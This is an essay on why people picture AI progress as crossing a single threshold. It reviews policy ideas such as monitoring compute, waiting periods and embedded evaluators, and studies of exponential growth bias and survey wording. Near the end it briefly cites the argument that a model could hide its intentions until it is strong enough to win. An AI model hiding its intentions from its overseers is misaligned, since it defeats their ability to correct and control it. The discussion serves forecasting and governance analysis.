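One alternative is to make requirements rise with capability. Suppose a law made companies spend 10% of their agents' computing power on monitoring at an index score of 150, and another percentage point for every two points above that. An error of 5 points in the score would change the requirement by only 2.5 percentage points, so companies and regulators would have little reason to fight over it. But many safety decisions can't be made by degrees, such as whether to publish a model's weights or start the next training run. A sliding scale also has no focal point, so companies can haggle over every step.

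Amodei has proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, a company wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, to leave time for tests. If a new model arrived every two months, a 30-day wait would keep researchers on an older one half the time. Anthropic has separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Days are easy to count, so a waiting period avoids most of the difficulty of measuring ability, although somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier. The wait only delays the model's use, so if the tests are inconclusive when it ends, the company has to fall back on its own judgment.

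Companies can report regularly on risk without setting a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, partly because it had found its old thresholds hard to judge. In the new version, the company promises regular risk reports and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three figures for the public to follow: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Readers of such reports can see gradual changes that a yes-or-no threshold would hide. But a report doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and the company that writes it decides what to leave out, as it did with METR's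 assessment.

Outside evaluators who work within the company could reduce that problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo does this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but July's events support it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes these agreements but finds that they fall short of what Altman pledged in September.

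Another proposal would limit how companies use their computing power, regardless of what their models can do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts the share it uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Companies would log every job on their chips for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%, still far below 66%. Unlike a fixed limit on operations, a limit on the share would keep working as algorithms improved, but it would allow more computing power as the supply of chips grew.

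The auditors would still need to know which jobs count as improving capabilities. Training a model to find security flaws, for example, could help defenders and also produce a better model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather count too much than too little. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. It would be very hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research, so they propose a more complicated definition that leaves room for that research but gives companies more to dispute.

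## Why the threshold picture persists

Legislators and companies set thresholds because a rule has to start applying somewhere. Forecasters, journalists and researchers don't need thresholds for that reason, but many of them also describe advanced AI as arriving at a particular moment, even when their own charts show steady progress. Possible explanations range from human psychology to company marketing, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

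### Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become if it keeps multiplying. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the right answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), give an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 22,026 five years later. When a quantity really grows by a factor of $e^b$ a year, people's guesses behave as if the factor were

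$$\alpha\, e^{\beta b}$$

For most people $\alpha$ is about 1, and $\beta$ is about 0.2 when they see numbers and 0.04 when they see a graph. In the example $b$ is 1, so a typical person who sees numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and expects about 400.

METR's time horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year. Someone who accounted for only a fifth of that exponential growth rate would expect the horizon to grow by a factor of $10^{0.2} \approx 1.6$ in a year. The true figure would then be about six times what they expected, and the change would look like a leap even though progress had stayed on trend.

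People make this mistake outside the laboratory too. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year, not the 20% someone might assume, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

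*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the pandemic. But the bias also appears in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 people extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

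How the data are presented also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports a much smaller bias when people hear doubling times instead of growth rates. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking series instead of growing ones, and the typical student's estimates then reflected more than half of the rate. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that longer series don't help.

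Even specialists make a version of this mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The bias is a good explanation of why steady progress keeps surprising people, but a poor one of why they expect a single decisive event, since someone who underestimates growth should mostly expect AGI to come late. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on exponential trends. The forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* typically expected human-level AI by 2040, and their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. People can therefore expect a decisive event and still forecast progress accurately.

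### Labels on a continuous scale

People also exaggerate differences between things that have different labels. In 1963 the psychologists Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes showed participants eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. For some participants they marked the four shorter lines A and the four longer ones B. These participants judged the gap between the longest A and the shortest B to be about twice its real size. In 2002 Olivier Corneille and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people estimated lengths in units they didn't normally use, such as inches for Belgians.

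Few people have a sense of how much one point on an AI index means, so labels such as "AGI" or "High capability" may strongly affect how they see the difference between two models. This is a guess, because the experiments used lines rather than AI models.

Medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad are an example of labels on a continuous scale. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. In 2025 its Gemini Deep Think model scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction of a gold medal as successful. One more point in 2024 would have brought the first gold forward by a year, and one fewer in 2025 would have delayed it, with almost no difference in the systems' ability.

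Labelling a boundary can make it look sharper, but it doesn't explain why people draw the boundary at human level or expect AI to become uncontrollable beyond it.

### Questions that need a date

For a prediction to be checkable, a forecaster has to name an outcome and a deadline. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project that avoids vague questions about AGI. One of its questions is when self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips. That share could rise smoothly, with nothing special happening at 20%, but the answer would still be a date.

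The best evidence of how this affects forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

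| Chance of reaching the milestone | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' even-odds dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist largely of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of full automation within 122 years.

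Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions got different answers. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to think about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They may also have pictured physical work, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

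Smaller changes also affected the estimates. Researchers gave the task milestone a 50% chance within 17 years when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but within 34 years when they were given a year and asked for a probability. Wording can have far larger effects on estimates of rare events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

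The median respondent in 2023 put only a 20% chance on explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80% within thirty years. Respondents named a year because the researchers asked for one, not because they expected a sudden change then. This is good evidence that the form of a question can make a belief in gradual change look like a prediction of an event.

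Newer surveys have the same problem. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the question was whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If agreement rose slowly from 10% to 90% over fifteen years, it would still pass 50% on a particular day. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares this forecast with two others:

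| Forecast | What has to happen | Year |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel, June 2026 | AI surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs | 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI can take over the coding at an AI company | 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |

Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in scoring its own predictions. Of its previous ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed. But nobody can score a prediction like "AGI 2027" without a definition of AGI.

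A clear question doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts put an 81% chance on AI solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at only 30%.

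Deadlines also affect how forecasts look afterwards. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had counted one success among five settled predictions, all from a collection of the "loudest" ones. Todd looked instead at how late AI company leaders' predictions came true, and found that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Most of those predictions would count as failures if judged by their deadlines, but they would have been useful to someone planning for the next few years.

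Forecasters who build detailed models still have to choose a level at which to declare an event. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had based the date on METR's time horizons, but admitted that they didn't know which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

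The need for a date explains much of the precision in forecasts, but not why people find the underlying idea convincing, since Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a date.

### Releases and firsts

AI companies improve their models continually but release them as named versions. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on some index, and the company releases a new model every three months. Its customers see no change for three months and then a jump of 3.5 points. The jumps come from the release schedule, and the company could halve them by releasing twice as often.

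Journalists, meanwhile, look for firsts and arrivals. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article, has a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Its summary is about AI speeding up research, a process that companies can already measure.

Headlines like this are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they cause anyone to believe in a threshold. Frequent releases might equally teach people to expect many small improvements. Good and Vinge also described a decisive change decades before chatbot subscriptions existed.

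### Apocalyptic stories

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is inadequate, and a transformed one is coming in which people will have new and better bodies. In the AI books, people get these bodies by moving their minds into machines. Geraci also thinks these promises help researchers win money and prestige.

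Kurzweil had already rejected the comparison with religion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that his view was "not a matter of faith but one of understanding" and pointing to the trends he had measured. Yudkowsky made a more general reply in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, arguing that people would probably start flying-saucer cults whether or not aliens existed, so the cults are not evidence against aliens.

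The resemblance Geraci describes is real, but it fits the endings of these books better than their accounts of how people get there. Moravec pictured machine ability as slowly rising water, and Kurzweil insisted that his curve had no break. Yudkowsky's forecast departs from the pattern in a different way, since he promises no one salvation and thinks governments could prevent the disaster by stopping the research. Old stories may help explain why readers remember a singularity better than a growth rate, but they can't explain where the critical point of a feedback loop is.

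### Who gains from a moment

AI companies can raise money and recruit staff more easily with a single great goal than with a promise of steady improvement. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". The Economist, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspects that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing".

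The threshold picture also helps campaigners, because a near date creates urgency and a clear line gives them something to demand. Sceptics can point to predicted dates that passed without AGI, and because there is no agreed definition, they can always deny that it has arrived.

These interests don't all favour saying the moment is close. A company that predicts superintelligence next year may attract investors, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate the company. Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from an announcement of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose.

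A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that someone is exaggerating. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters made larger errors than company leaders, who had far more to gain from AI's success. Someone who discounted every company forecast as marketing would have made worse predictions over that period.

### The word "AGI"

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people use the term AGI mainly to predict a "phase change", after which the world will work differently, or to say that AI still has a long way to go.

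Toner compares the concept of AGI to a cloud. From far away it looks like a single point, and in the early 2000s people could talk about AGI without worrying about the details. AI is now inside the cloud. It meets some people's definitions of AGI and falls well short of others'. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

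Toner recommends that anyone predicting a phase change name the milestone and explain why it would matter. For example, fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment. AI that could run its own power supply and chip factories would no longer need people. If AI were conscious, people's obligations to it would change. Because AI's abilities are jagged, these milestones could come many years apart, but calling them all "AGI" makes it easy to imagine them happening together.

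This explains better than marketing does why people imagine one moment instead of several. But the direct evidence that the word affects people's beliefs is mostly expert opinion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that such terms influence how people think about AI, and recalled that some of the field's founders wanted to call it "complex information processing". If they had succeeded, people might have found the subject less frightening, but this can't be tested. The term also can't explain Good's or Vinge's predictions, which came before it.

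In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The levels describe gradual progress better, but it is still difficult to decide when a system has reached each one.

### A picture that is partly right

Some people may believe in thresholds because thresholds exist. Within a year or two, models can go from failing at a long task to usually completing it. A feedback loop in AI research also has a critical value, though crossing it might change very little at first.

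A decision can also be a threshold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. AI's research ability could improve gradually for years, but a company that acted on this preference would dismiss its researchers at a particular time.

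In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They changed their forecast of an event because of a measurement, which is hard to attribute to a story or a slogan.

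Todd also considers AI 2027 one of the more accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. That pace supports its estimates of speed, but is much weaker evidence that the later milestones will have the effects AI 2027 describes, because none of them has happened yet.

The idea is partly true, but that also can't explain its whole history. People believed in a decisive moment for decades before anyone had measured AI speeding up its own development. Since there are several real thresholds, the evidence for them doesn't support a single date.

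### Explaining a belief is not refuting it

It is tempting to conclude that if bias, stories and money explain why people believe in thresholds, there are no thresholds. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. Probability theory shows what is wrong with it. Let $T$ be the claim that AI will cross a dangerous threshold, and let $B$ be the fact that many people believe this. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(\text{not } T \mid B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)}$$

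Suppose someone would give the claim a 30% chance based on the arguments alone. If they thought people were twice as likely to believe it if it was true as if it was false, its popularity would raise their estimate to about 46%. If they then learned that people would believe it equally often either way, they should return to 30%. They should go below 30% only if people were less likely to believe in a threshold when it was real than when it wasn't.

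Explaining why people hold a belief can still remove some of the evidence for it. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar survey questions is a good reason to give little weight to "2047". But the argument that a model could hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win doesn't depend on a survey, so the gap doesn't affect it.

### The same test for gradual change

Exponential growth bias may be one cause of belief in gradual progress. Someone who expects a 1.6-fold increase when a tenfold one is coming will think next year will be much like this year. The bias therefore explains complacency better than it explains belief in a threshold. It doesn't explain the more careful cases for gradual change, since Christiano and Davidson expect extremely fast growth, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on how slowly organisations adopt technology.

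There is only weak evidence that logarithmic charts also reassure people by showing exponential growth as a steady straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that such charts improved the forecasts of its 122 participants, whose errors were largest when they used ordinary axes late in an epidemic. In a study of Canadians by Sevi and colleagues, logarithmic charts left policy views essentially unchanged.

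The idea that change is gradual suits anyone who would rather not act yet. If no particular year is decisive, a government can always put off a law for another year, and a company can present each model as only slightly riskier than the last. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". OpenAI would benefit if the public found that comforting. But the record score on Epoch AI's index did rise in small steps, regardless of Altman's interest in a calm public.

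A belief is more worrying when it doesn't respond to evidence. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave the same 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines being able to do every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date they expected for such machines moved 13 years closer. Perhaps researchers saw no evidence in those years of how sudden the change would be. They may also have been giving a round number in answer to a question they had hardly thought about.
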